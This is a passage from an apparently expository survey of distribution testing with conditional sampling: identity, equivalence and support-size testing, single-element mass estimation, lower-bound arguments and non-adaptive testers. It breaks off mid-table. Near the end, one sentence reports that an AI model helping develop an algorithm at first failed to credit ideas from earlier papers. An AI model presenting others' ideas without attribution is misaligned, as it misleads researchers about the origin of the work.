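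The geometric distribution is an easy case because its first seven elements hold more than 99% of the probability. When the probability is spread over many light elements, the tester has to find a suitable x and divide the lighter elements into several sets. It first draws about 1/ε candidates from D*, which takes no queries because D* is known. If D is ε-far from D*, some elements are less probable under D than under D*, and their shortfalls add up to at least ε. If each of these elements falls short by a fraction β, their total probability under D* must be about ε/β. The tail of x consists of x and every element after it when the domain is sorted from most to least probable under D*. For a typical element that falls short, the tail contains at least half of this total, so it has probability at least ε/(2β).

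For each candidate x, the tester divides the tail into sets that are each between one and two times as probable as x under D*. If most of these sets have about the same probability under D as under D*, then x has too little probability relative to them. The tester picks a set at random, queries its union with x, and detects the discrepancy in about 1/β² queries. If most of the sets are less probable under D by a fraction of β/2 or more, the probability of the whole tail falls by order ε, and the tester can detect this with about 1/ε² ordinary draws. It uses the same draws for every candidate.

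The remaining possibility is that D lowers the probability of some sets and not others. The sets all have similar probabilities under D*, so the tester treats each as a single element of a nearly uniform distribution and compares them with each other. It tries each size of discrepancy in turn, as in the refined uniformity tester, which keeps the total number of queries at Õ(1/ε²).

### Estimating the distance to a known distribution

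Tolerant identity testing asks for the distance between D and D* to within ε. Narayanan solves this problem with Õ(1/ε⁴) queries, the first bound for it that does not depend on N. An earlier bound, implied by the work of Canonne and colleagues, was about log⁵N/ε⁵. The algorithm uses the identity

1 − d(D, D*) = Σᵢ min(D(i), D*(i)),

which is also the average of min(1, D(i)/D*(i)) when i is drawn from D*. The algorithm therefore needs to estimate D(i) for a modest number of elements drawn from D*. Conditional queries on i and sets of lighter elements with similar weight give the ratio of D(i) to the probability of i's whole tail, and ordinary draws give the probability of the tail.

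This fails if the tail has much less probability under D than under D*, because ordinary draws then rarely land in it. An exact tester could reject in this case, but a tolerant one has to produce an estimate. Narayanan's algorithm discards the tail and estimates the rest. Each term in the sum is at most D(i), so a tail with little probability under D contributes little. Narayanan left open whether Õ(1/ε²) queries would be enough, as they are for estimating the distance to uniformity.

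### When neither distribution is known

In equivalence testing, the tester has conditional access to two unknown distributions, D₁ and D₂. It can still draw from both to find elements whose probabilities differ, but it no longer knows which elements are less likely than a given element x or how many of them together would match x's probability.

Canonne and colleagues gave two testers, one of which uses only pair queries and ordinary draws. It draws a small set of representatives from D₁, such that nearly every draw from D₁ has a probability close to that of some representative. If D₂ is far from D₁, then either many elements have probabilities close to a representative's under D₁ but not under D₂, or the elements close to some representative have a different total probability under D₂. The tester checks for both differences with about log⁶N/ε²¹ queries. The other estimates the probabilities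 of individual elements by querying arbitrary sets, and uses about log⁵N/ε⁴ queries.

Falahatgar and colleagues reduced the dependence on N from log⁵N to about log log N by choosing the balancing set at random. Let W be the average of D₁ and D₂, which the tester can draw from by tossing a coin to decide which distribution to use. Sort the elements by their probability under W, and define tails as before. The tester doesn't know this order, but the analysis can use it. The useful elements are those whose relative difference between D₁ and D₂ is unlike that of their tail, where the relative difference of a set A is

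v(A) = (D₁(A) − D₂(A)) / (D₁(A) + D₂(A)).

Such elements must exist if D₁ and D₂ differ. Suppose instead that every element had the same relative difference as its tail. The heaviest element's tail is the whole domain, which has probability 1 under both distributions, so its relative difference is zero. The heaviest element must then be equally probable under both. Removing it leaves a tail that is also equally probable under both, so the same holds for the second element, and repeating this down the list shows that D₁ and D₂ are equal. Falahatgar and colleagues prove a quantitative version, in which the relative differences of x and its tail are of order ε apart on average when D₁ and D₂ are ε-far and x is drawn from W.

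The tester therefore draws x from W and builds a random set that should have about the same weight as x and represent its tail fairly. To do this, the tester includes every other element of the domain independently with probability ρ = W(x)/W(T), where T is the tail of x. The tail elements in this set then have an expected total weight of about ρ·W(T) = W(x). In the example with ten groups, if x is in the third group, ρ is about 10⁻¹⁰. The random set then contains about 10²⁰ elements of the last group, about 125 of the fourth, and usually none of the first two, and its total weight is close to that of x.

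Elements much heavier than x could get into the set, and a single one might outweigh everything else. To remove them, the tester draws elements from the set, compares each with x using pair queries, and discards any that the queries return at least three quarters of the time. This removes elements more than four times as heavy as x and keeps those no heavier than x. Elements slightly heavier than x are almost impossible to distinguish from those slightly lighter, so some will remain. If the weights of many of them relative to x differ between the two distributions, the tester finds one and detects the difference by comparing it with x. If only a few do, they have little effect on the weight of the set.

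The last step is to query the union of x and the set under both distributions and compare how often each returns x. Falahatgar and colleagues measure the gap between two frequencies u and v by

(u − v)² / ((u + v)(2 − u − v)),

and the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to this value. Telling 0.50 from 0.51 takes on the order of 10,000 samples, but telling 0 from 0.01 takes only about 200, although the absolute difference is the same.

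### Searching for the right scale

The tester can't calculate ρ because it doesn't know W(x) or W(T). The tail has at most N elements, none heavier than x, so ρ lies between 1/N and 1. An estimate within a moderate factor is enough, but that still leaves about log N scales to consider, or 100 for strings of 100 bits. If the guess is 1,000 times too high, the set is so heavy that x almost never appears, and if it is 1,000 times too low, almost every answer is x. Either way, the tester learns little about whether D₁ and D₂ differ.

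These failures show which way to adjust the guess, so the tester can use binary search. It starts with ρ = 1/√N, lowers the guess if x appears too rarely and raises it otherwise. Searching 100 scales takes about seven steps, and searching log N scales takes about log log N. The tester can't detect when it has reached the right scale, so it runs the full comparison at every step and reports a difference if any comparison finds one. With the thresholds set strictly enough, equal distributions are unlikely to trigger a false alarm at any step. The tester uses Õ(log log N/ε⁵) queries in total.

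Adar, Fischer and Levi (2025) later reduced this to log log N/ε + 1/ε⁵, up to logarithmic factors in 1/ε, using a better method for estimating the probability of a single element (*Optimal mass estimation in the conditional sampling model*). The table below gives the bounds for N = 10¹², ignoring constants and the logarithmic factors hidden by the tilde.

| Problem and type of query | Bound | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
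|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, ordinary draws | √N/ε² | 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ |
| Identity, pair queries | √(log N)/ε² | 600 | 60,000 |
| Identity, arbitrary sets | 1/ε² | 100 | 10,000 |
| Equivalence, ordinary draws | max(N^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), √N/ε²) | 2 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Equivalence, arbitrary sets (2015 bound) | log log N/ε⁵ | 5 × 10⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Equivalence, arbitrary sets (2025 bound) | log log N/ε + 1/ε⁵ | 10⁵ | 10¹⁰ |

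Identity testing takes far fewer samples when the tester can condition on arbitrary sets than when it uses ordinary draws, at both accuracies. For equivalence testing at ε = 0.01, this advantage almost disappears on a domain of this size, because the factor 1/ε⁵ largely offsets the weaker dependence on N. The advantage returns on larger domains. For strings of 100 bits, the factor N^(2/3) in the number of ordinary draws is already about 10²⁰.

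The two problems also differ in how many times the tester has to wait for answers before choosing its next sets. Kamath (2026) observes in *Tight Bounds for Equivalence Testing with Non-Adaptive Conditional Samples* that the identity tester of Falahatgar and colleagues can work with a single round of adaptivity, making one batch of queries and using the answers to choose a second. The binary search for equivalence uses a new round at each step. It is an open question how many rounds an equivalence tester needs to get down to log log N queries.

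### Why equivalence testing depends on N

The two problems differ in what the tester can infer from an unbalanced set. In identity testing, the tester can calculate from D* exactly how often a query on x and a chosen set should return x, so any other frequency is evidence that D is not D*. When both distributions are unknown, the tester cannot calculate this frequency, and an unbalanced set may simply be the wrong size. The tester then has to search for the right size, which a description of D* would have provided.

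Fischer asked at a workshop in 2014 whether a constant number of queries might be enough for equivalence testing. Acharya, Canonne and Kamath (2018), in *A Chasm Between Identity and Equivalence Testing with Conditional Queries*, proved that it is not, because any tester needs Ω(√(log log N)) queries, even to tell equal distributions from ones at distance 1/4. Testing equality with a known distribution takes only a constant number of conditional queries at a fixed distance. This kind of gap doesn't appear with ordinary draws, where both problems take a power of N.

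Their proof relies on a simplification due to Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues. Whether two distributions are equal doesn't depend on the names of the elements, so a tester gains nothing from the names. It can choose its next step based only on which earlier answers each new answer equals and which earlier query sets contain it. For the i-th answer, this is 2(i − 1) yes-or-no facts. Over q queries there are about q² such facts, so the tester's decision tree, a diagram of everything it might do, has at most 2^(O(q²)) nodes.

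Each node fixes the size of the next query set, and a set of a given size is useful for only some of the scales on which the two distributions might differ. Acharya and colleagues construct random pairs of distributions for which the tree needs on the order of √(log N) nodes to distinguish equal pairs from distant ones. So q² must be at least of order log log N, and q at least of order √(log log N).

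The square root comes from the size of the tree, and no refinement of this counting argument could remove it. Proving a bound of log log N in the same way would require showing that each answer gives the tester only about a constant amount of useful information, rather than an amount that grows with every query. In *Tight Lower Bound on Equivalence Testing in Conditional Sampling Model*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and Kumar (2023) instead defined a weaker oracle that is easier to analyse, proved the lower bound for it, and then showed that it is roughly as powerful as the full oracle for equivalence testing. Their bound is log log N up to factors of log log log N, so the binary search is close to optimal.

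The dependence on ε is less well understood. The best lower bound that Kamath lists is of order log log N + 1/ε², with the same small factors hidden, while the upper bound is log log N/ε + 1/ε⁵. At ε = 0.01, the number of queries known to be enough is about a million times the number known to be necessary.

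## Estimating one element's probability and the size of the support

The number of queries needed for equivalence testing depends on N because the tester has to search about log N scales for a set of the right weight. A similar search determines how many queries it takes to estimate the size of a distribution's support or the probability of a single element. It is simplest for support size, where the algorithm only needs to know whether a set contains any outcome with non-zero probability.

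### Searching for the size of the support

Suppose the algorithm builds a random set by including each element of the domain independently with probability 2^(−k). If the support has s elements, the set misses all of them with probability

(1 − 2^(−k))^s ≈ e^(−s/2^k).

The set almost certainly contains part of the support when 2^k is much smaller than s, and almost certainly misses it when 2^k is much larger. The change happens within a few values of k around log s.

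Let N = 2⁶⁴ and s = 2⁴⁰, so that only one element in about 17 million belongs to the support.

| k | Average number of support elements in the random set | Chance that the set misses the support |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 256 | 10⁻¹¹¹ |
| 38 | 4 | 2% |
| 40 | 1 | 37% |
| 42 | 1/4 | 78% |
| 48 | 1/256 | 99.6% |

The algorithm can find the right k by binary search. It starts at the middle value, k = 32, where every set contains part of the support, so k is too small. It then tries 48, where nearly every set misses the support, so k is too large, and then 40, where a little over a third of the sets miss. A few dozen random sets at each value, with one query per set, are enough to tell these cases apart. The search takes at most about seven steps here, and about log log N in general. With ordinary sampling, the problem takes about N/log N draws, which is 2⁵⁸ here.

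Once k is roughly right, the size of the support is about 2^k·ln(1/f), where f is the fraction of sets that miss. If the support were 10% larger than 2⁴⁰, the chance of a miss at k = 40 would be 33.3% instead of 36.8%, a difference that reaches twice the standard deviation of the noise after about 760 queries. For a support 1% larger, this takes about 70,000 queries. An estimate within a factor of 1 + ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² further queries, whatever the value of N.

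The total is O(log log N + 1/ε²) queries. Chakraborty, Kumar and Meel derive this bound in *Support Size Estimation* (2022) from a 2016 result by Falahatgar and colleagues for algorithms that ask only whether a set contains any of the support. Acharya and colleagues note that such questions resemble those in group testing, which looks for the defective members of a large population by checking whether chosen groups contain at least one.

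### Recognising a miss

The search works only if the algorithm can tell when a set S contains no element of the support. Under the rule of Canonne and colleagues, querying such a set ends the run in failure. Chakraborty, Kumar and Meel observe that one can work out which set caused the failure, so they treat the failure as an ordinary answer showing that D(S) = 0.

Under the rule of Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues, a query on a set with zero probability returns a random member of the set, so the answer alone doesn't show whether the set contains part of the support. Acharya and colleagues solve this with a reference element r outside the support. When a query on a random set returns x, the algorithm queries the pair {x, r} several times. Every answer is x if x has non-zero probability, and otherwise x and r are equally likely. To find r, the algorithm picks some elements uniformly at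 random, compares them in pairs and keeps the one with the lowest probability.

There may be no such r, because the support may cover the whole domain. The algorithm therefore begins by testing whether the support covers nearly everything, which requires every non-zero probability to be at least τ/N for some constant τ. Some such assumption is unavoidable under the random-answer rule. Suppose D is either uniform on one half of the domain (the heavy half), or the same except that a total probability of 2^(−1000) has been moved to the other (light) half and spread evenly over it. The support is twice as large in the second case. But a query inside the light half returns a uniformly random member in both cases, and a query that includes any heavy element almost never returns a light one. Under the failure rule, a few queries on single random elements distinguish the two cases, because about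 half of them fail in the first case and none fail in the second. The O(log log N + 1/ε²) algorithm therefore needs no assumption about small probabilities.

The algorithm of Acharya and colleagues uses Õ((log log N)/ε³) queries. It tries increasing upper bounds on s, with exponents that grow geometrically, until one is large enough, and then does a binary search between the last two. Because it searches for the right scale and the final answer at the same time, it has about (log log N)/ε candidate bounds, and it checks each to accuracy ε with about 1/ε² queries. For N = 2⁶⁴ and ε = 0.1, this is about 6,000 queries, ignoring constants and the logarithmic factors hidden by the Õ. An algorithm that finds the scale first and measures precisely only once needs about 100.

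The sets must also be large. In the example, the random set at k = 40 has 2²⁴ elements. Chakraborty, Kumar and Meel show that if an algorithm can make ordinary draws and condition only on sets of at most b elements, even a constant-factor estimate of the support size takes Ω(N/b) queries, and O(N log log N/b) are enough. The hard distributions have very small supports. For example, one element might hold almost all the weight, while a few hidden elements either share a probability of 2^(−1000) or have none. Only a query that contains a hidden element and leaves out the heavy one can distinguish the two cases, and a set of b elements contains any particular hidden element with probability about b/N. Pair queries, which are almost as good as arbitrary sets for testing uniformity, are therefore nearly useless for estimating support size.

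### A lower bound from a guessing game

Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues had proved that support-size estimation takes at least on the order of √(log log N) queries, by counting the nodes of a decision tree. Chakraborty, Kumar and Meel raised this to

Ω( log log N + 1/(ε² log(1/ε)) ).

Their proof of the first term uses a game between Alice and Bob. Alice picks an integer x between 1 and log N uniformly at random and sends Bob a message from which he has to work out x. By Shannon's source coding theorem, which relates a message's length to the uncertainty it removes, the message must contain on the order of log log N bits.

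Alice can build the message from a support-size algorithm. For each x, the distribution D_x has support {1, ..., 2^x}. Element j has probability 2^(−j), except that the last element has the same probability as the one before it, so that the total is 1. Support sizes for neighbouring values of x differ by a factor of two, so an estimate within a factor of 4/3 identifies x. Alice runs the algorithm on D_x and sends Bob a record of the answers. The players share the algorithm's random choices, so Bob knows the first query set and can work out each later set from the answers so far. He can then compute the algorithm's estimate and hence x.

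Alice sends only the position of each answer within the query set. Writing each answer in full would take up to log N bits, far more than the log log N that the game requires, and the argument would give no useful lower bound on t. The positions are usually small because the probabilities in D_x fall so fast that the oracle almost always returns one of the smallest members of the set. For the set {3, 10, 500}, if all three are in the support, it returns 3 about 99% of the time. The average position is less than 6 however large the set is. With probability at least 5/6, the whole record of t queries takes at most 16t bits, so t must be at least of order log log N.

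This result describes growth and gives no useful number for realistic domains. When N = 2⁶⁴, Alice needs only about six bits, so a bound of 16 bits per query doesn't rule out an algorithm that makes a single query.

For the term in ε, Chakraborty, Kumar and Meel use another communication problem, Gap-Hamming, in which two players each hold a binary string and must decide whether the strings differ in clearly more or clearly fewer than half of their positions. The upper and lower bounds for support size then match, except for a factor of log(1/ε) in the second term.

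### Revealing probabilities as well

The same lower bound holds for a stronger oracle, which returns an element j of the query set together with its probability D(j). This is surprising, because revealed probabilities can make the problem trivial. If D is uniform on 2⁴⁰ elements, the reciprocal of the probability returned with a single draw is exactly the support size. For any D, the average of 1/D(x) when x is drawn from D is the support size s. If every non-zero probability is at least 1/N, averaging 1/D(x) over about 1/ε² draws gives s to within ±εN, even without conditioning.

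But an error of ±εN is useless when the support is small. With N = 2⁶⁴ and ε = 0.01, the error is about 2⁵⁷, far more than a support of 2⁴⁰ elements. In the distributions D_x, the revealed probabilities also give almost no information about x. Element j has probability 2^(−j) in every D_x whose support contains it, unless it is the last element. Alice can describe a revealed probability with two extra bits, since she only has to distinguish the usual value, the value for the last element, and zero. The bound of 16t bits already includes these extra bits.

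The argument fails for an oracle that also reveals the conditional probability D(j)/D(S). Dividing D(j) by this number gives D(S), the exact weight of the query set. If S contains the powers of two 2, 4, 8 and so on up to N, its weight is different under each D_x, so a single query identifies x. The differences are extremely small, and Chakraborty, Kumar and Meel point out that the log log N bound still holds if the oracle gives D(S) only approximately.

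Such exact totals are also powerful in other problems. If two distributions differ on some element i, then once the other members of a set are fixed, the two distributions can give the set equal totals with i or without it, but not both. A random set that includes each element with probability 1/2 therefore has different totals under the two distributions at least half the time, so comparing totals on a few random sets tests equivalence. Chakraborty, Kumar and Meel test equivalence with two queries. This kind of access is available when a circuit specifies the distribution and software can both count the circuit's solutions and sample from them.

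For support size with exact totals, they could prove only a lower bound of Ω(log log log N + 1/(ε² log(1/ε))). To keep the totals from revealing x, they draw the probabilities at random from a continuous family, the Dirichlet distributions. They show that each answer then gives only a constant amount of information about x, as long as any two query sets are either disjoint or nested. An algorithm with t arbitrary queries can be simulated by one with at most 2^t queries that meet this condition, by splitting each set along the boundaries of the earlier ones. So 2^t must be at least of order log log N, and t at least of order log log log N. They conjecture that the true bound is log log N, in which case exact totals would not help with support size either. The best known algorithm uses O(log log N + 1/ε²) queries.

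### Why some elements have no usable estimate

Canonne and colleagues based one of their equivalence testers on a procedure called an approximate evaluation oracle. Given an element x, it returns a number within a factor of 1 ± ε of D(x), except that it may return "unknown" for elements in some set of small total probability. An algorithm designed to look up probabilities in a table can use this procedure instead. Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues independently built a similar procedure. Both use a number of queries polynomial in log N and 1/ε.

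No procedure can estimate every element's probability with a fixed number of queries. Suppose one element has probability 1 − η and the others share η equally. A query that includes the heavy element returns it with probability at least 1 − η, and a query that excludes it returns a uniformly random member of the set, whatever η is. Distinguishing η from η/2 therefore takes on the order of 1/η queries, a number that grows without bound as η shrinks.

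The exception depends on the total probability of all elements no heavier than x, including x itself, and not on D(x) alone. If this total is at least a threshold c, the procedure of Adar and colleagues must estimate D(x) to within a factor of 1 ± ε. If it is smaller, the procedure may return "too low" instead. When D is uniform on 2¹⁰⁰ elements, each has probability 2^(−100), but the total is 1 for every element, so the guarantee covers them all. The elements without a guarantee have total probability less than c.

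One of the earlier procedures works by repeated halving. It measures how often answers from the whole domain fall in the half that contains x, repeats this on each smaller half, and multiplies the log N fractions. The errors accumulate, so each fraction has to be accurate, and the number of queries grows at least with log N. Adar and colleagues instead compare x with a set of similar weight, which reduces the dependence on N to O(log log N).

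### A target set and a random filter

The comparison set comes from a target set, which contains every element no heavier than x and none that is 1.2 or more times as heavy. To decide whether y belongs to the target set, the algorithm queries the pair {x, y} many times and accepts y if its share of the answers is below a threshold between 1/2 and 6/11, which are the shares for equal weights and for a ratio of 1.2. The threshold is random, so the algorithm accepts elements slightly heavier than x with some intermediate probability. It can measure the weight W of the target set by making ordinary draws and testing each one, because W and D(x) add up to at least c for every x that the guarantee covers.

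W may be vastly larger than D(x), so the algorithm thins the target set with a random filter, which keeps each element of the domain with probability α. The filtered target set has average weight αW. If R is the filtered set, the average of D(R)/D(x) over random filters is αW/D(x), so that

D(x) = αW / average of D(R)/D(x).

One can estimate the ratio D(R)/D(x) by querying R together with x and counting how often x appears. This is practical as long as R and x have similar weights.

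In the support-size example, where D is uniform on 2⁴⁰ of 2⁶⁴ elements, let x be in the support. No other element is heavier than x, so the target set is the rest of the domain and W is almost exactly 1. A filter with α = 2^(−40) keeps about 2²⁴ elements, and on average one of them is in the support. The average ratio is therefore 1, and the formula gives D(x) = 2^(−40).

The algorithm classifies only the elements that appear in answers to its queries, since listing the whole target set would mean comparing x with every element of the domain. It queries the filter together with x, and if the answer is an element y that fails the comparison with x, it discards y and queries again. It records each decision so that it classifies y the same way if y appears again. Discards are usually few when the target set holds a substantial share of D, because the filter then keeps a similar share of it.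 Every conditional query includes an element already known to have non-zero probability, so the algorithm works under any rule for sets of probability zero.

### Binary search with unreliable comparisons

The right filter density is close to D(x)/W, which can lie anywhere between about 1/(2N) and 1. Like Falahatgar and colleagues, Adar and colleagues use binary search. They search the roughly log N powers of 1/2 in this range for the density α at which about 91% of the answers are elements other than x. A constant number of queries is enough to tell whether a given α is too low, too high or about right, with a small chance of error.

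An ordinary binary search can't recover from a wrong comparison, and if each comparison is right 99% of the time, a long enough search will probably make at least one error. Repeating each comparison enough times to make any error unlikely would fix this, but it would add a factor of log log log N. Adar and colleagues instead let the search backtrack. At each step it checks both ends of the current range as well as the middle, and if the answers are inconsistent with the target being inside the range, it returns to the previous, larger range. Each step moves towards the target with probability at least 97%, so the search can recover from occasional errors. After about 20 times as many steps as an error-free search would need, it is at a correct value with probability at least 2/3.

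With a suitable α, the rest of the work is independent of N. The algorithm averages D(R)/D(x) over about 1/ε² random filters and has to measure the ratio accurately for each of them. For the worst element covered by the guarantee, the total is

O(log log N) + Õ(1/(ε²c) + 1/ε⁵).

If x is drawn from D, the average number of queries is O(log log N) plus about 1/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors in 1/ε and 1/c. The average stays this low because the elements that need many queries are rarely drawn. If an element and everything lighter have total weight r, it takes about 1/r times as many queries, but a draw from D returns an element whose total is r or less with probability at most r.

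The dependence on N can't be improved. When D is uniform on its support, estimating the probability of one element in the support amounts to estimating the support's size. If the support is a random set of about N/2^k elements, with k unknown, this estimate reveals k, and finding k among about log N possible values takes on the order of log log N queries.

The main version of the algorithm makes about 2 × 10²² pair queries to compare x and y once, which is more than the size of a domain with 2⁶⁴ elements. Adar and colleagues call this constant unrealistic and give a variant that has reasonable constants but makes slightly more queries asymptotically.

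### Distances, histograms and label-invariant properties

Adar and colleagues solve several other problems by using the procedure's estimates in place of exact probabilities. The bounds below omit constants, logarithmic factors in 1/ε, and factors of log log log N.

| Problem | Queries that are enough | Queries that are necessary, as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence of two unknown distributions | log log N/ε + 1/ε⁵ | log log N |
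| Distance between two unknown distributions, to within ±ε | log log N/ε² + 1/ε⁷ | log log N |
| Histogram, to accuracy ε | log N · log log N/ε⁷ | log N/ε |

The distance between D₁ and D₂ is the average of max(0, 1 − D₂(x)/D₁(x)) when x is drawn from D₁. Every term lies between 0 and 1, so estimating both probabilities for about 1/ε² draws is enough. A draw from D₁ may be an element whose probability under D₂ is hard to estimate, so each estimate can take up to about log log N + 1/ε⁵ queries, which gives the total in the table.

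An equivalence tester needs fewer draws because it only has to find one element on which the estimates clearly disagree. If the distributions are ε-far, the elements whose probability is lower under D₂ than under D₁ by a fraction of at least ε/2 have total probability at least ε/2 under D₁, so a few times 1/ε draws will probably include one. The estimates also take fewer queries. If the distributions are equal, a draw from D₁ is also a typical draw from D₂, and estimating its probability usually takes few queries, so the tester can reject whenever an estimate takes many more.

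With conditional sampling, the number of queries needed to estimate the distance depends on N in almost the same way as the number needed to test equality. Adar and colleagues describe this similarity, which ordinary sampling lacks, as surprising. For N = 2⁶⁴ and ε = 0.1, the bound for estimating the distance is about 10⁷ queries, ignoring constant factors, and nearly all of that is from the term 1/ε⁷. Ordinary sampling takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ draws.

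The histogram of a distribution is the list of its probabilities without the names of the elements. A property is label-invariant if renaming the elements never changes whether a distribution has it, so the histogram determines every label-invariant property. Uniformity and having a support of at most N/2 elements are both label-invariant. Equality with a known distribution usually isn't, because swapping the names of two elements with different probabilities would destroy it. A tester that has learned the histogram to within ε/2 can check any label-invariant property without further queries, by computing whether a distribution with that histogram is within ε/2 of having the property.

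To learn the histogram, the algorithm divides the possible probabilities into ranges, each a factor of 1 − ε below the last. It can ignore elements with probability far below ε/N because together they hold little weight, which leaves about log N/ε ranges. The algorithm draws elements from D, estimates their probabilities and records what share of the draws falls in each range. Learning a distribution over log N/ε ranges takes about log N/ε³ draws, and estimating the probability of each draw takes about log log N + 1/ε⁴ queries, so the total is within the bound in the table. Estimates near a boundary may fall into a neighbouring range, but this changes the result only slightly.

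For the lower bound, Adar and colleagues construct a label-invariant property that takes Ω(log N/ε) queries to test. The best earlier lower bound for such properties was about log log N. They start from linear codes, which are sets of strings defined by linear equations, for which a tester has to read a large part of a string to tell whether it belongs. They then encode the strings as histograms and show that a tester for the resulting property would yield a tester for the code. The same bound applies to learning the histogram, because a learned histogram is enough to test any label-invariant property. For distributions over n-bit strings, the hardest label-invariant property therefore takes at least on the order of n/ε conditional queries to test, even when the tester can condition on arbitrary sets. About n log n queries are enough at constant ε.

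## What is lost when all queries are fixed in advance

Most of the testers described so far are adaptive, which is possible only because the algorithm chooses the set for each query. The uniformity tester, for example, has to draw x from D before it can query the pair {x, y}.

A non-adaptive tester fixes all its query sets at the start, though it may choose them at random. This lets it make all its queries at once. A biologist whose cultures take a week to grow would rather run a thousand side by side than one after another. However, a non-adaptive tester needs about log N times as many queries as an adaptive one. The results below assume that a query on a set of probability zero returns a random member of the set.

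### What a fixed set can detect

Suppose the domain has N = 2⁶⁴ elements and D is uniform on an unknown set of 2⁴⁰ of them. An adaptive tester can detect that D isn't uniform on the whole domain in the same way as it detects the favoured half. It draws an element x from D, then queries the pair consisting of x and an element picked uniformly from the domain.

A non-adaptive tester chooses its query sets before it knows any element of the support, so it can't deliberately include x. About one random pair in 8 million contains an element of the support. For every other pair, the oracle returns either element with equal probability, as it would if D were uniform. Larger random sets work only if the tester includes each element with the right probability, called the density.

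- At density 2⁻⁶⁰, the set has about 16 elements and almost certainly misses the support, so the answers are uniform.
- At density 2⁻²⁰, it contains about a million elements of the support. The answers hardly ever repeat, so they look like draws from the whole set.
- At density 2⁻⁴⁰, it contains one element of the support on average. More than a third of such sets contain exactly one, and every query then returns that element. If D were uniform, the set's 17 million elements would all be equally likely.

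The tester doesn't know the size of the support, so it has to try every density.

### Random sets at every density

Kamath and Tzamos (2018), in *ANACONDA*, turned this idea into a general method. Their algorithm repeats the following steps.

1. Choose j uniformly from 1 to 2 log N.
2. Build a set S by including each element of the domain independently with probability 2⁻ʲ.
3. Query S m times under each of the two distributions.
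4. Reject if some element's share of the answers differs noticeably between them.

If no repetition leads to a rejection, the algorithm accepts. When one distribution is known, as in uniformity testing, the algorithm can simulate the answers to queries on that distribution.

Checking a set takes few queries because the algorithm looks only for a single element with a large discrepancy. About 1/ε² queries are enough to estimate all the elements' shares at once to within ε, however many elements there are. Finding a set in which one element stands out is harder. If D gives one element an extra probability of ε and spreads the rest evenly, that element stands out in the whole domain. If D instead raises a random half of the probabilities by a fraction ε and lowers the others by the same fraction, no element stands out in the whole domain. However, a random pair contains one element of each kind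 about half the time, and their shares are then (1 + ε)/2 and (1 − ε)/2.

Kamath and Tzamos prove that if D is ε-far from uniform, a random set from steps 1 and 2 has probability at least of order 1/log N of containing an element whose share differs by order ε from its share under the uniform distribution. About log N sets are therefore enough, with about log log N/ε² queries on each, so uniformity testing takes Õ(log N/ε²) queries in total.

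The identity tester divides the domain into about log(N/ε) groups within which the known distribution's probabilities differ by at most 1%. It runs a version of the uniformity tester inside each group, then checks the groups' total probabilities with ordinary draws. This takes Õ(log²N/ε²) queries.

Equivalence testing is harder to analyse. Conditioning on a set reveals a change in an element's probability only if the probability of the rest of the set changes by a different factor. If D₂ doubles both, the conditional distribution stays the same. When both distributions are unknown, either probability can vary in complicated ways. Kamath and Tzamos could guarantee a suitable set only about once in log⁶N tries, and a discrepancy of only about ε/log³N in that set. Detecting it takes log⁶N/ε² queries, so the total is Õ(log¹²N/ε²).

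The log¹²N bound was the first for non-adaptive equivalence testing that is polynomial in log N, but it improves on ordinary sampling only for very large domains. For N = 2⁶⁴, log¹²N is 2⁷², which is 256 times the size of the domain, while ordinary sampling takes about 2⁴³ draws at constant ε. Ignoring constants, the non-adaptive method needs fewer samples only when N exceeds about 2¹²⁵.

### From log¹²N to log N

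In October 2026, Kamath lowered the bound for equivalence to Õ(log N/ε²) with almost the same algorithm. The first of the two main changes is the measure of discrepancy. Suppose an element's share of the answers is u under D₁ and v under D₂. Kamath and Tzamos compared |u − v| with a threshold. The new algorithm instead uses the relative measure from the adaptive equivalence tester of Falahatgar and colleagues, which gives a gap between two small shares more weight than the same gap between two shares near one half. Random sets often contain many elements of similar weight, so the shares are small, and a test of the absolute gap then uses far more queries than it needs.

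The analysis also reverses the order of the adaptive argument, in which Falahatgar and colleagues first draw x and then search for the density that balances it. Kamath first fixes a density ρ and then considers the elements x whose weight W(x), averaged over the two distributions, is about ρ. At most 1/W(x) elements are as heavy as x, so a random set of density ρ leaves out all the heavier ones with probability at least about 1/4. If the set contains x, the lighter elements in it have total weight at most about W(x) on average, so x gets a sizeable share of the answers. Only one element can be the heaviest in a given set, so the contributions of different elements add up without double counting. When D₁ and D₂ are ε-far, the average discrepancy of a random set is at least some η, of order ε²/log N up to a factor of log(1/ε).

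An average discrepancy of η could arise in several ways. Every set might have a discrepancy of about η, in which case one set with 1/η queries would be enough. Or one set in 1/η might have a discrepancy close to 1, in which case the tester should try 1/η sets with a few queries each. Covering both cases would take 1/η sets with 1/η queries each, or about log²N/ε⁴ queries in total.

The other change avoids this by searching over the size of the discrepancy. For each threshold t = 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to η, the algorithm tries about t/η sets and makes about 1/t queries on each. With N = 2⁶⁴ and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, 1/η is 6,400. The algorithm makes a few queries on each of 6,400 sets at the largest threshold, about 80 queries on each of 80 sets near the middle, and 6,400 queries on a single set at the smallest. Each of the 13 or so thresholds takes about 6,400 queries, so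 the total is roughly 80,000 instead of 41 million. The refined uniformity tester based on pairs saves queries in the same way.

The constants in the proof are much larger than this illustration suggests, and they make 1/η about 3 billion for the same N and ε. Kamath takes full responsibility for the correctness of the algorithm and its analysis, but reports developing them with an AI model that at first failed to credit ideas from earlier papers.

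### Why each query helps at about one scale

Kamath also proves that any non-adaptive equivalence tester needs Ω(log N/ε²) queries. In the proof, an adversary picks one of the log N sizes 2, 4, 8, …, N at random, then a random support of that size, s, so the tester does not know the right scale. In the equal case, both distributions are uniform on the support. In the other case, D₁ gives probability (1 + ε)/s to each element in a random half of the support and (1 − ε)/s to each of the rest, and D₂ does the opposite, so the two are at distance ε.

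How much a query can reveal depends on the number m of support elements in its set. If m is 0, the answer is a random member of the set in both cases, and if m is 1, the answer is always the one support element. When m is large, the set contains nearly equal numbers of raised and lowered elements, and their effects mostly cancel. Kamath bounds the value of a query by ε²h(m), up to a constant, where h(m) is 0 for m = 0 or 1 and 1/√m otherwise. A tester can succeed only if the values of all its queries add up to at least a constant.

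Take N = 2⁶⁴ again, and a query set of 2²⁴ elements.

| Size of the support | Average number of support elements in the set | Average of h |
|---|---|---|
| 2³⁶ | 1/16 | 0.001 |
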